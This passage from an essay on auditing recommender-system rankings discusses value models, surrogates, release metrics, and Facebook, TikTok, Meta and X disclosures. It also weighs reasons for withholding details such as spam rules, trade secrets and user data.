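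An auditor needs measurements of everything that the company can't print. If the predictions are inputs to the value model, the company can calculate exchange rates for a random sample of viewings and report their spread for different groups of users. This would show, for example, whether the survey counts for less with new viewers. But these rates are based on derivatives, which describe only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the survey prediction has no effect on a network's output until the prediction passes 0.5. The exchange rate at video A, where the prediction is 0.30, would be 0, and a reader might conclude that the survey never matters. The company should therefore also report the effect of larger changes in a prediction, such as from 0.30 to 0.60.

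A paired-item test, in which an auditor compares the scores of two items that are alike in all but one respect, works even when the inputs are hidden states. In an expert opinion published by Leibniz-HBI, Gregor Wiedemann argued that political preferences once visible in X's code are now built into its trained model. He offered no test of this claim, but an auditor could run one with pairs of posts that match in length, tone and author's follower count and differ only in political side. The pairs need to match closely, because if the posts on one side are also angrier, the test measures anger as well as politics.

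EMER is also harder to audit because it scores each video relative to the other candidates. One of its inputs is a video's rank on each prediction divided by the number of candidates. In a normal list of about 500, the video with the third-highest chance of a share gets 3/500, or 0.006. In a list of two, the only possible values are 0.5 and 1. An auditor who submitted only a pair would therefore be testing the model on a list length that never occurs in use. The auditor needs to insert the pair into many real candidate lists and should report how often one video ranks above the other.

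The raw scores of different viewers may not be comparable either. EMER learns partly from the difference between two scores in the same list, and adding 10 to every score in that list would not change the differences or the order. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to make learned rewards easier to read by transforming them without changing which policy is best. Subtracting each list's average score would similarly make a ranker's scores easier to read, but it would not simplify the trade-offs behind them.

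### Remove one part at a time

Engineers can find out what a label or input contributes by training a version of the model without it. He et al. did this with EMER and tested each version on real users against the old hand-written formula.

| Version | Time in the app | Likes | Follows | Comments | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EMER | +1.39% | +0.44% | +0.21% | +0.70% | +0.33% |
| No labels from users' responses | +1.05% | −0.54% | −1.53% | −1.18% | −1.45% |
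| No labels from other models | +0.94% | −1.69% | +0.05% | −1.16% | −1.54% |
| Fixed loss weights | +1.23% | −1.49% | −1.39% | −7.41% | −8.09% |
| No division by watch time | +1.24% | −1.65% | −7.95% | −6.66% | −10.83% |

The bottom row concerns EMER's division of the predicted chance of each interaction by the predicted watch time. He and colleagues explain this with the example of a user who has 20 seconds to spend. A 20-second video with an 80% chance of an interaction fills the session and brings 0.8 expected interactions. A 10-second video at 70% and a 5-second video at 40% together bring 1.1 and leave five seconds over. The division therefore favours short videos. Without it, shares fell by more than a tenth, an effect that a disclosure would miss if it listed "shares" among the outcomes but omitted the division.

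As with Netflix's proxy rewards, results on logged data could be misleading. The version without the division agreed with the predicted follows better than the old formula did on logged data (0.680 against 0.561), but follows dropped by almost 8% with real users.

Removing one part at a time can also understate the importance of parts that overlap. If likes and comments carry much the same information, the network can make up for losing either one, so both will look unimportant unless they are removed together. Each version also has to be trained and then tested on real users, so a regulator can realistically ask for only a few.

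### Fit a surrogate and state its accuracy

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. The usual choice for a ranker would be a weighted sum, which brings back the familiar weight table. Take the invented network's score with its extra term, and suppose that P(finish) and P(worth) both average 0.5 with standard deviations of 0.2, that P(share) has one of 0.01, and that the three are unrelated. The best-fitting weighted sum is

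surrogate = 2 × P(finish) + 10 × P(share) + P(worth) − 0.5

The summary accounts for 97% of the variation in the real scores, and most companies would be pleased to publish one that good. When comparing two videos with the same chance of a share, we can leave out the share term.

| | P(finish) | P(worth) | Real score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video G | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
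| Video H | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The network puts H first, but the surrogate puts G first. Nearly everyone finishes G and hardly anyone thinks it was worth their time, so it is the kind of video the survey was meant to catch. Here the surrogate makes the service look worse than it is, but with a different network the error could just as easily make it look better. As well as an overall accuracy figure, the company should therefore report how often the surrogate puts neighbouring items in the right order, and how accurate it is for unusual items and for each group of users.

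A surrogate can also fail because it lacks information that the real model has, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) listed as an open problem. In Pantheon, for example, hidden states improved the ranking beyond what the predictions alone could achieve, so a surrogate built only from the predictions cannot fully reproduce it. A surrogate that is accurate on familiar data may also be inaccurate on other data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the same warning about the reward models used to train chatbots, which can closely match people's recorded preferences and still train the chatbot to behave in unintended ways.

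### Let auditors query a frozen copy

In all the methods so far, the company chooses the questions. With query access to a frozen copy, auditors can submit their own inputs and see the scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) shows what such access can reveal. The study had language reward models, which score chatbots' answers, score every possible single-token answer to its questions (a token is a word or part of a word). The scores changed with how the question was framed. The models also undervalued words for identity groups compared with independent human ratings, and a description of the training method would not have revealed that undervaluation.

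That search was exhaustive only because the answers were so short. Kuaishou has billions of videos and hundreds of millions of daily users, so an auditor could test only a tiny fraction of the combinations and might miss a problem confined to a small group. Query access therefore works best when the auditor has a specific suspicion to test.

The copy has to include the value model's inputs as well, because Pantheon can't score anything without the ranking model's hidden states, and EMER needs realistic lists of competing items. If auditors can also read the hidden states, they can try probing, which means training a simple model to predict a particular property from them. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does this for six dimensions of preference in language reward models. On a video platform, a probe might show that the hidden states reveal whether a viewer is a teenager, but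 it would not show that the score uses this information.

An auditor's frozen copy of the model also goes out of date. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video recommender that learns continuously from survey answers. Its designers decided against using a frozen model as a reference in training because it would soon be outdated. The company should therefore save a new copy at regular intervals, so that an authority investigating a complaint from March can query the model that was running in March. It also matters whether the copy matches the live system. Anyone can query X's small public model, but that model does not rank X's feed.

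### An explanation can be inaccurate or selective

Cao and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that Pantheon keeps the "exact same order of importance" among objectives as the old formula. The paper uses Kendall's τ to measure how closely the final ranking agrees with the ranking by each prediction.

| Agreement with the final ranking | Old formula | Pantheon |
|---|---|---|
| Long view | 0.210 | 0.141 |
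| Like | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| Follow | 0.105 | 0.102 |

These are three of the six predictions the paper tested, in one of two settings. Likes ranked above follows under the formula, but follows rank slightly above likes under Pantheon, and the same swap occurs in the other setting. The gap is tiny, and the mistake about the order is probably innocent. But even a correct statement of the order would have left out the larger change, a one-third drop in agreement with long views.

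A true explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Chen, Piao and colleagues studied a commerce platform that attached short reasons to its recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Users found these reasons vague and noticed that they mentioned only good points. One news engineer warned Kareem and colleagues in an interview that explanations "can be manipulated a lot".

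The invented service, for example, could truthfully report an exchange rate of 0.75 by choosing video A as its example, or advertise a surrogate that is 97% accurate without mentioning video G. A regulator can limit this choice by fixing the sample, the groups and the measure of accuracy before the company runs any tests, and by requiring it to publish the cases where its explanation gave the wrong order.

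## Report the metrics that decide which changes are released

Platform staff keep changing the value model, whether it is a table of weights or a trained network. Engineers test new labels, weights and models on some users, and managers keep the changes that improve the release metrics. This process is a second optimization loop around model training. After hundreds of rounds, the ranking is tuned to the release metrics, even if its formula includes none of them.

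### Two sets of weights

The invented service has tested two changes to its formula. Set 1 raises the weight on sharing from 10 to 20, and Set 2 raises the weight on the survey from 1 to 4.

| | Time spent | "Worth my time" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | +0.8% | −1.0% |
| Set 2 | +0.1% | +0.9% |

If managers release whichever set raises time spent the most, viewers get set 1. If they release the set with the better survey result, as long as time spent doesn't fall, viewers get set 2. Either way, the service can publish an accurate table of weights, but readers can't tell from it which rule the managers applied, or that they had a choice.

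Managers could also add the two metrics together. If they value a 1% rise in time spent k times as much as a 1% rise in "yes" answers, set 1 scores 0.8k − 1.0 and set 2 scores 0.1k + 0.9. Set 1 scores higher when k is above about 2.7. The value of k reflects the company's priorities as directly as the survey's weight w does, but k is not in the scoring formula.

Suppose instead that the rule is to raise time spent unless satisfaction falls significantly. Set 1 would lower the share of "yes" answers from 56% to about 55.4%. A fall that small is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with about 60,000 answers in each group. The service gets one answer per 50,000 viewings, so each group would need 3 billion viewings. In a smaller test, set 1 would probably pass, and the service could truthfully report that it had found no significant fall in satisfaction.

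Facebook has had the same difficulty. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes an internal document that calls measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". The paper summarises a workshop of 18 people from industry and research, with seven large platforms represented.

### Four levels of goal

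Cunningham and colleagues point out that "the platform maximises X" can mean four different things.

| Level | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goal for a team or the whole company | Daily users |
| Holdback objective | Team goal over 6 to 12 months, measured against users who did not get the new features | Difference in daily users |
| Launch objective | Decides whether to release a feature, usually after one or two weeks | Change in clicks |
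| Value function objective | Prediction inside the ranking formula | Probability of a click |

Disclosing the formula covers only the bottom row. Release metrics, strictly defined, are in the row above it. But a manager whose own goal is measured in daily users has little reason to approve a launch that reduces that number, so a disclosure should cover the top three rows. Otherwise a company can deny optimising for time spent because that is true of one row, even though time spent determines the decisions in another.

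### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports from leaked documents that the company planned a new metric that December, called "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018. Product managers' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He said passive viewing was worse for people's well-being and that he expected time spent to fall.

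Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second, less publicised motive in internal memos. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook if engagement kept declining. The company scored interactions in points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
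| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Facebook organised the feed to produce more MSI and used the same MSI points to measure whether the change had worked. A test judged by those points can't show that the points themselves are wrong. One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each share and comment had earned the full 30 points, the post would have scored the same as 870,000 likes, and the argument would have counted as a success in both the ranking and the evaluation.

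The change did fairly well by its own measures. In August 2018 tests, time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned comments and reshares. In an internal report of April 2019, two of them described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift its posts from 50% to 80% negative.

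Hagey and Horwitz report that in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test from the same year in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, compared with users who did not get it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. These results can all be true, because users outside the new ranking still saw posts by publishers who had adapted to it. Comparing the two groups therefore misses any harm that reached both.

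In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on these problems, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook was already removing it for civic and health information, where early tests of the change had reduced false content. Stepanov wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," referring to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric. Her memo contains a nearly complete release rule, missing only how large a tradeoff would count as "material." A table of ranking weights would have disclosed the boost but not this condition for removing it.

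Facebook's replies deserve some weight. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Spokesman Andy Stone said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The documents are good evidence of what staff knew and how managers made decisions, but much weaker evidence of how much the change affected politics.

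### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) gives an unusually complete history of one weight in this system.

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes". In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts. Staff proposed cutting the weight that year, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute, and a later attempt also failed. When the company finally cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

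The volumes make the last result less surprising. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction and one per like, angry reactions would have supplied about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from likes. Like reports on X, angry reactions probably had little effect on the average post but a large effect on a few. Facebook had argued about their weight for more than a year. A public log of each proposal, its test and the reason for the decision would have let outsiders ask what the company thought it would lose.

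### TikTok's internal guide

A leaked TikTok document sets out goals at several levels. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* described it in the New York Times in December 2021. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic and, according to Gizmodo, said it was meant to explain the algorithm to less technical employees.

*Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021) summarises the guide's simplified formula, which combines likes, comments, watch time and whether someone played the video. The guide also names four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The "ultimate goal" is to add daily active users. According to the Times passage that Inverse quotes, TikTok pursues this through two metrics: retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent.

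A reader who had only the formula would know that watch time counts, but not that the company wants watch time because it brings more daily users. The guide also says the app sometimes shows a "forced recommendation" on a new subject because someone who sees too many videos of one kind "would quickly get bored and close the app". In public, TikTok could describe the same feature as a way to discover new interests, which may also be true. But if variety stopped helping retention, TikTok would no longer have the guide's reason to keep the feature. The guide is now five years old, and the published accounts give no figures for how TikTok trades one goal against another.

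### Time goals at Meta

Lawsuits over harm to young people have since brought more of Meta's goals into the open.

| Evidence | Content |
|---|---|
| Email from Zuckerberg, 2015 | Aim to raise time spent by 12% in 2016 |
| Internal email, 2016 | Instagram's overall goal was "teen time spent" |
| Later "milestones" | Daily Instagram use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026 |
| Testimony about 2022–2023 | Instagram refused a safety default because of its "core metrics" |

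Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) mentions the first item, and The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes the second. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) covers the February 2026 trial in Los Angeles where the milestones came up. A lawyer contrasted them with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. Zuckerberg answered that Meta once had such goals, but he later decided its teams should have "focused on utility and value instead". He called time spent a proxy for whether people find the service valuable.

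His account could be accurate. The milestones amount to growth of about 5% a year, and a company can forecast how much people will use its product without telling any team to increase that use. A disclosure should label each such number as a forecast or a target and name the people whose performance reviews depend on it.

George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team, told a court in Oakland in August 2026 that his team wanted a reminder to take breaks switched on by default for younger teenagers. He said they did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Ortutay (2026) explains in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* that he meant Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. This is one former employee's account of one decision, and Meta later made the reminder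 the default for teenagers. If he is right, though, a drop in time spent could block a release even at a company whose teams had no goal to increase it. Engineers call a metric that can block a release a guardrail, and a list of teams' goals would omit it.

Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, less than ten days after the Oakland trial began. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to limit teenagers' daily time on its apps. TikTok had settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff days before the trial in that case, so it did not have to defend its own goals there.

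### Aims besides engagement

A company may want more from a ranking than time spent. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares platforms' objectives with a benchmark of independent advice and identifies fifteen objectives besides time spent, eleven of them mainly commercial. The right-hand column of the table adds a metric that might indicate each.

| Aim | Possible release metric |
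|---|---|
| Third-party transaction monetisation | Commission on other sellers' sales |
| Own-offer monetisation | Sales of the platform's own products |
| End-user surplus extraction | Average price paid for similar items |
| Sponsored recommendation | Fees for better positions |
| Advertising inventory generation | Advertisements shown per visit |
| Preference learning | Improvement in predictions of each user's tastes |
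| Engagement and retention | Time spent; users who return |
| Perception shaping | Users' opinion of the platform's prices or range |
| Operational demand steering | Orders filled from well-stocked warehouses |
| Ecosystem dependence | Other services of the company that users take up |
| Preserving the gateway | Purchases made through the platform instead of directly from sellers |

The remaining four aims are third-party persuasion, ideological and social influence, welfare and the public interest, and platform integrity and safety. For each aim on the full list, a company can state whether it has a metric and whether that metric can stop or start a release.

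The release metric can settle what a formula leaves open. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, give a simple rule for a shop:

score = v − αp

Here v is what the shop estimates an item is worth to the shopper, p is the price, and α sets how much the price counts. Suppose one jacket is worth €50 to a shopper and costs €45, while another is worth €40 and costs €25. At α = 0, the first jacket ranks higher, 50 to 40. At α = 1, where the rule ranks by what the shopper gains, the second ranks higher, 15 to 5. The order changes at α = 0.5.

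If the sellers' costs are equal, α = 0 also gives equal weight to the gains of shoppers and sellers. So the same formula could come from a shop that wants to treat both sides evenly or from one whose commission rises with the price. If the log recorded that managers moved α from 1 to 0 because commission rose by 3%, readers would have good evidence of the shop's motive. They still couldn't be certain, because one metric can serve several aims. More time spent, for example, also makes room for more advertisements.

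### Results after a year

Moehring and colleagues surveyed platforms' disclosures under the EU's rules and found nothing about the metrics used to judge recommenders or the teams that build them. They want platforms to explain how each published measure of long-term value is calculated, what period it covers and which groups of users it includes, including the heaviest users. Platforms should also publish the few results by which managers judge product teams. Companies may track thousands of metrics, and a complete list would hide the ones on which pay and recognition depend.

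They also want every platform to keep a holdout group, a random set of users whose version of the service stays frozen for at least 12 months while everyone else gets new releases. The frozen group would still get changes meant only to prevent immediate harm. The company would compare how many people in each group still use the service after 1, 6 and 12 months, survey both groups, and measure harms and benefits such as conflict and well-being. It would publish the totals and start a new group every year. An independent auditor would check that the company maintained the old models, because a neglected holdout would make the new version look good.

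The case for waiting a year rests partly on tests in which the early result pointed the wrong way. Cunningham and colleagues collect two.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality terms from some users' ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and then rose after three months |

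A company that released whatever raised activity in a two-week test would have made the wrong decision in both cases, even for its own business. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures increase long-term retention. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though there was no clear public evidence at the time. The 2025 experiments that added survey-based scores to a social media ranking have since provided some. This evidence does not support dropping engagement altogether. When Facebook and Instagram gave people roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

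A holdout also catches losses that are too small for any single test to detect. Suppose the invented service releases ten changes in a year, and each lowers "yes" answers by 0.5%. The service would need about 240,000 answers per group to detect one of these losses. Together, the changes lower "yes" answers by 4.9%, from 56% to 53.3%, a loss it could detect with about 2,500 answers per group.

The comparison lumps a year's changes together, so it can't show which of them caused an effect. It also misses effects on creators, as Facebook's tests did. An average may also conceal a concentrated harm, since an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and none for the rest. Broad measures such as well-being usually move by less than 0.05 standard deviations in ranking experiments lasting up to six months, so a finding of "no effect" needs a margin of error.

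### The metrics entry and the change log

The hypothetical service can put its release rule in one table. It now surveys 1 in 100 viewings during tests because the normal rate gave too few answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily viewers, meaning people who start at least one video that day |
| Ranking team's goal | 2% more daily viewers than in the holdout after 12 months; counts towards bonuses |
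| Launch metric | "Worth my time" answers |
| Guardrails | Time spent may not fall by more than 0.5%, or advertising revenue by more than 1% |
| Rule when several versions pass | Release the one with the most "yes" answers |
| Test | Two weeks; 250 million viewings and 100,000 survey answers per group |
| Smallest significant change in "yes" answers | 0.8% |
| Groups reported separately | Under-18s, new viewers, heaviest 1% of viewers |
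| Holdout | 1% of viewers, frozen on 1 December 2026 for 12 months |
| Exceptions | The head of product may override the rule; the log gives the reason |

The entry shows that managers judge each change by the survey but judge the team by the number of daily viewers. If the two measures conflict, the team will have a reason to ask for exceptions, and readers will know to look for them.

The change log then records how the company applied the rule. Outsiders have had to reconstruct such logs themselves. For *The news feed is not a black box*, McNally and Bastos compiled 52 Facebook ranking updates from 2011 to 2020 by hand and matched them with about a million Guardian articles. Engagement with hard news shifted roughly three weeks after the updates. Given that delay, an imprecise date could lead a researcher to attribute a shift to the wrong change, so the log should give both the day the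 company announced a change and the day it reached users.

| Date in force | Change | Test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | Survey weight from 1 to 4 | Time +0.1%; "yes" answers +0.9%; advertising revenue −0.2% | Released under the rule |
| Never | Sharing weight from 10 to 20 | Time +0.8%; "yes" answers −1.0%; advertising revenue +0.6% | Rejected; fewer "yes" answers than the other version |
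| 3 December 2026 | Scores halved for videos of a dangerous challenge | None | Released as an exception for safety; review on 17 December |

A company would most like to leave out the second row, but that row is the best evidence that the service follows the rule, because following it meant giving up time and revenue. Listing hundreds of failed tests would make rows like this hard to find, so the service lists a rejected change only if it beat the released version on the company goal, the launch metric or a guardrail.

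## Decide what to withhold, and from whom

A complete disclosure record covers everything from the definition of a finished video to the tests that managers rejected, and parts of it could be misused. Companies give four main reasons for withholding information: posters would manipulate the ranking, rivals would copy it, the training data would expose users, and in the United States the government may not be allowed to force a company to speak. Each reason justifies withholding only some items. A company may also have good grounds to hide an item from spammers but not from an auditor.

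### Manipulation by people who post

People who know how a ranking works can use that knowledge to push their own posts ahead of better ones. AI Futures gives the example of Google, which keeps the details of its search algorithm secret so that firms paid to raise a page's position can't exploit them. AI Futures accepts that disclosure would lead to some manipulation and make spam filters less efficient, and calls this an "inevitable drawback" of its proposal.

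The argument for withholding is much weaker for formula weights than for spam rules. The invented service gives sharing a weight of 10. A creator who learns this will try to make videos people want to share, which is what the weight is meant to encourage. Some creators will beg for shares instead, but the service already cancels the sharing term for those videos.

Now suppose the service also ignores shares from any account that sends the same video more than 50 times an hour. A spammer who knows the limit will send it 50 times an hour. Ordinary viewers gain nothing from knowing the exact number because they never come near it.

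Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts would like to know the weights too, because they show which action is most worth faking. But the exact weights may add little for someone who already knows which actions count. Social Media Today reports complaints from X users that lists of accounts to block have long circulated, and that the blocks could reduce the targets' reach. Anyone who wants to hurt a poster this way only needs to know that blocks count against a post.

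X's August release is the closest thing to a test of the argument. Advice on how to exploit it appeared the same day, when Malk told readers that a shared link was worth 40 likes and that people who optimised for likes were "invisible". Two weeks later, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, offered to teach musicians how native video, "reply loops" and link penalties affect promotion. This advice is evidence that people wanted to use the weights, but not that they succeeded or that feeds got worse. X could find out from its own logs by comparing how many posts asked readers to copy the link before and after 13 August.

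### Where X drew the line

TechNews reported that Musk promised in July to publish X's code without exceptions once a security review was done, but the August release made several exceptions. The most important were the prompts for the language models that classify posts. A comment in the code gives X's reason, that "prompts are excluded to reduce gameability of the system". Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blog post by Clayton Bax, quotes the comment and traces how X uses one of these prompts to catch coordinated spam in replies.

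The check begins with a filter that decides which replies to examine. A language model then reads the conversation and picks out suspected spam, and fixed rules discard the weaker findings. If a finding survives, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and can add a visibility tag that limits how far the reply travels. X withheld the main prompt, but a spammer can learn the following from the public code:

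- The check skips replies under posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers.
- It skips direct replies to the original post and looks only at those deeper in the conversation.
- It drops a finding if the model flagged only one post.
- It drops a finding if the original author has already replied to the suspect.

These rules are probably at least as useful to a spammer as the prompt. X has other spam checks, so a spammer who gets past this one could still be caught. But if the aim was to prevent gaming, X's choice of what to withhold is odd.

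The public rules also show that the filter skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score and from accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials. Voters might care about this exemption, and a plain-language summary such as "we detect coordinated spam" would have omitted it. Spam rules can contain policy decisions as well as technical settings, so a platform that withholds the settings should still publish whom it exempts.

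*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists other things that X withheld. X's comment about gaming refers only to prompts, but we can ask whether the same reason justifies withholding each of these items.

| Item withheld | Does the risk of gaming justify it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts that detect spam | Yes for the exact wording, but X could publish a general description |
| Prompts that detect bait | Only partly, because honest posters need the definition to avoid breaking the rule |
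| Severity cut-offs, replaced in the code by 9.99 | Yes, because a poster could stay just below them |
| The production model's learned weights | Partly, because spammers could test posts on a copy; privacy and trade secrets are better reasons |
| How X builds each user's history of actions | Hardly, because posters do not control what viewers have done |
| The advertising auction | Not for ordinary posts; the likelier reason is commercial |

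SpaceXAI, which is in the same group of companies and hosts the ranking code, publishes prompts for its Grok chat assistant. Willison quotes a statement that the company leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. This is compatible with withholding the prompt for a spam classifier, because spammers want the classifier to fail, while people chatting with Grok want its prompt to work. But a prompt that judges whether a post is bait or of poor quality defines what X values, so it is more like a training label than a spam-detection prompt.

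### Showing users their own tags

X also released a tool called "Under the Hood", which lets some users see the visibility tags on their own account and posts. In the announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X wrote that it wants people to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". The pilot went to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month.

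Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) describes the report X gave a blogger who got access at the end of August. The report covered July, when the blogger had posted 383 times. X had tagged two of those posts, or 0.52%, as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who did not follow the blogger. The report did not identify the two posts. It came in JSON, a format meant for software, and Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) judged it hard to read for anyone unwilling to open a raw file.

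Roboin Blog suspects that X left out the details to prevent abuse. Monthly totals do slow down a spammer. A spammer who knows only that the invented service's limit on repeated shares is between 1 and 1,000 an hour can find it in about ten tests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. That might take an afternoon with instant feedback, but it takes ten months with one report a month. A spammer with 31 old accounts, however, could test 31 rates at once and need only two reports.

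An honest user loses more, because people tagged by mistake can't learn which posts caused the trouble or dispute the tags. The tag in the report was called SPAM_HIGH_RECALL, and the name suggests a classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means more false alarms. In 2023, X at least told users why it had labelled their account as sensitive and let them appeal, although Fortune (2023) found it unclear how the appeals worked. X could keep its exact spam rules secret and still tell users, after a delay, which of their posts were tagged.

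The tool may also miss some demotions. In the code that Bax read, X does not apply the spam tag to government accounts or accounts with a high reputation score, but it can still set the ranking score of their replies to zero. Roboin Blog's file has fields for tags but not for ranking scores, so a report in that format would not reveal the demotion. X's software counts how often it skips the tag for this reason. Publishing that count would show whether this is rare or common, and would not help spammers.

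EU users have a stronger claim to an explanation. Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons when a platform restricts a post for breaking its rules, and demotion counts as a restriction. In *Excluded to reduce gameability*, Bax argues that platforms have no gaming exemption from this duty. That is slightly overstated, because Article 17 does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, which would include much bulk spam. It does apply to an ordinary user whose post a classifier has mistaken for spam.

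In September, X also began using the tool to tell users when local laws had reduced their posts' visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). The risk of gaming is no reason to withhold that information, since the restriction comes from a law that anyone can read.

### Trade secrets

The second reason for secrecy is that a rival could copy a system that took years to build. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company should apply this test to each item separately instead of claiming protection for "the algorithm".

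A weight on its own has little value to a rival. At the invented service, viewers share about 1% of videos, so a weight of 10 on shares adds an average of 0.10 to the score. If a rival's viewers share 5%, the same weight adds 0.50, so the rival would still have to tune its own weights. A trained model is worth more, and so is a record of failed tests, because it would save a rival from repeating them.

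X's approach supports this distinction. It kept its production model but released its ranking code and weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Slashdot, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, expected people to be "fairly shocked" at how much it had released. One company's choice doesn't prove that publication is harmless, and X may have less to lose than the market leaders. But since X has published its weights, other platforms now have to explain why publishing theirs would seriously harm them.

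Companies can also mistake embarrassing information for a trade secret. Tech Policy Press accepts that some secrets are legitimate but suspects that much of the resistance to disclosure is meant to avoid embarrassment. It recalls that Meta executives worried about "giving away too much" when outsiders found unflattering data. AI Futures concedes that profits may fall if users learn what a service optimises for and dislike it, but counts this as a success because customers would be acting on accurate information.

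A platform can show even a real trade secret to a regulator or auditor who has a duty to keep it confidential. Trade secrecy can therefore justify keeping a model from competitors, and hence from the public, but not from everyone.

### Privacy

Platforms have good reason to be careful with training data. According to Tech Policy Press, Facebook let outside developers collect profile data about users' friends from 2010 to 2015 without asking the friends. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, exploited such data, and the resulting scandal led platforms to restrict access. They have cited privacy when resisting new demands for data ever since.

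Protecting users' privacy is a reason to withhold records of what people watched and any trained model from which someone could recover those records. Label definitions, weights, reward values and release rules don't describe a person, so a company that cites privacy to withhold any of them, such as its survey weight, is misusing the argument.

Statistics about groups fall in between. Differential privacy can protect people by adding random noise, so that any published result is almost as likely whether or not a particular person is in the data. For a count to which each viewer contributes at most one answer, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 answers.

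| | Large test | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 100,000 | 50 |
| "Yes" answers | 56,000 | 28 |
| Typical noise, in percentage points | 0.014 | 28 |

The noise makes no practical difference to the large test but makes the result for the small group useless. A platform can therefore publish its main results safely, but a researcher studying how the feed treats a small minority needs supervised access to the original data. Tech Policy Press also notes a concern that the noise makes earlier research harder to replicate.

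### Compelled speech in the United States

US companies can argue that a law requiring them to explain their ranking violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts apply the lenient test from Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case, when a law requires a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of its services. They may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to other kinds of compelled speech.

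In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts and required them to explain individual removals. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. Those courts must ask whether the duty to explain removals unduly burdens expression. The majority also wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, but did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour.

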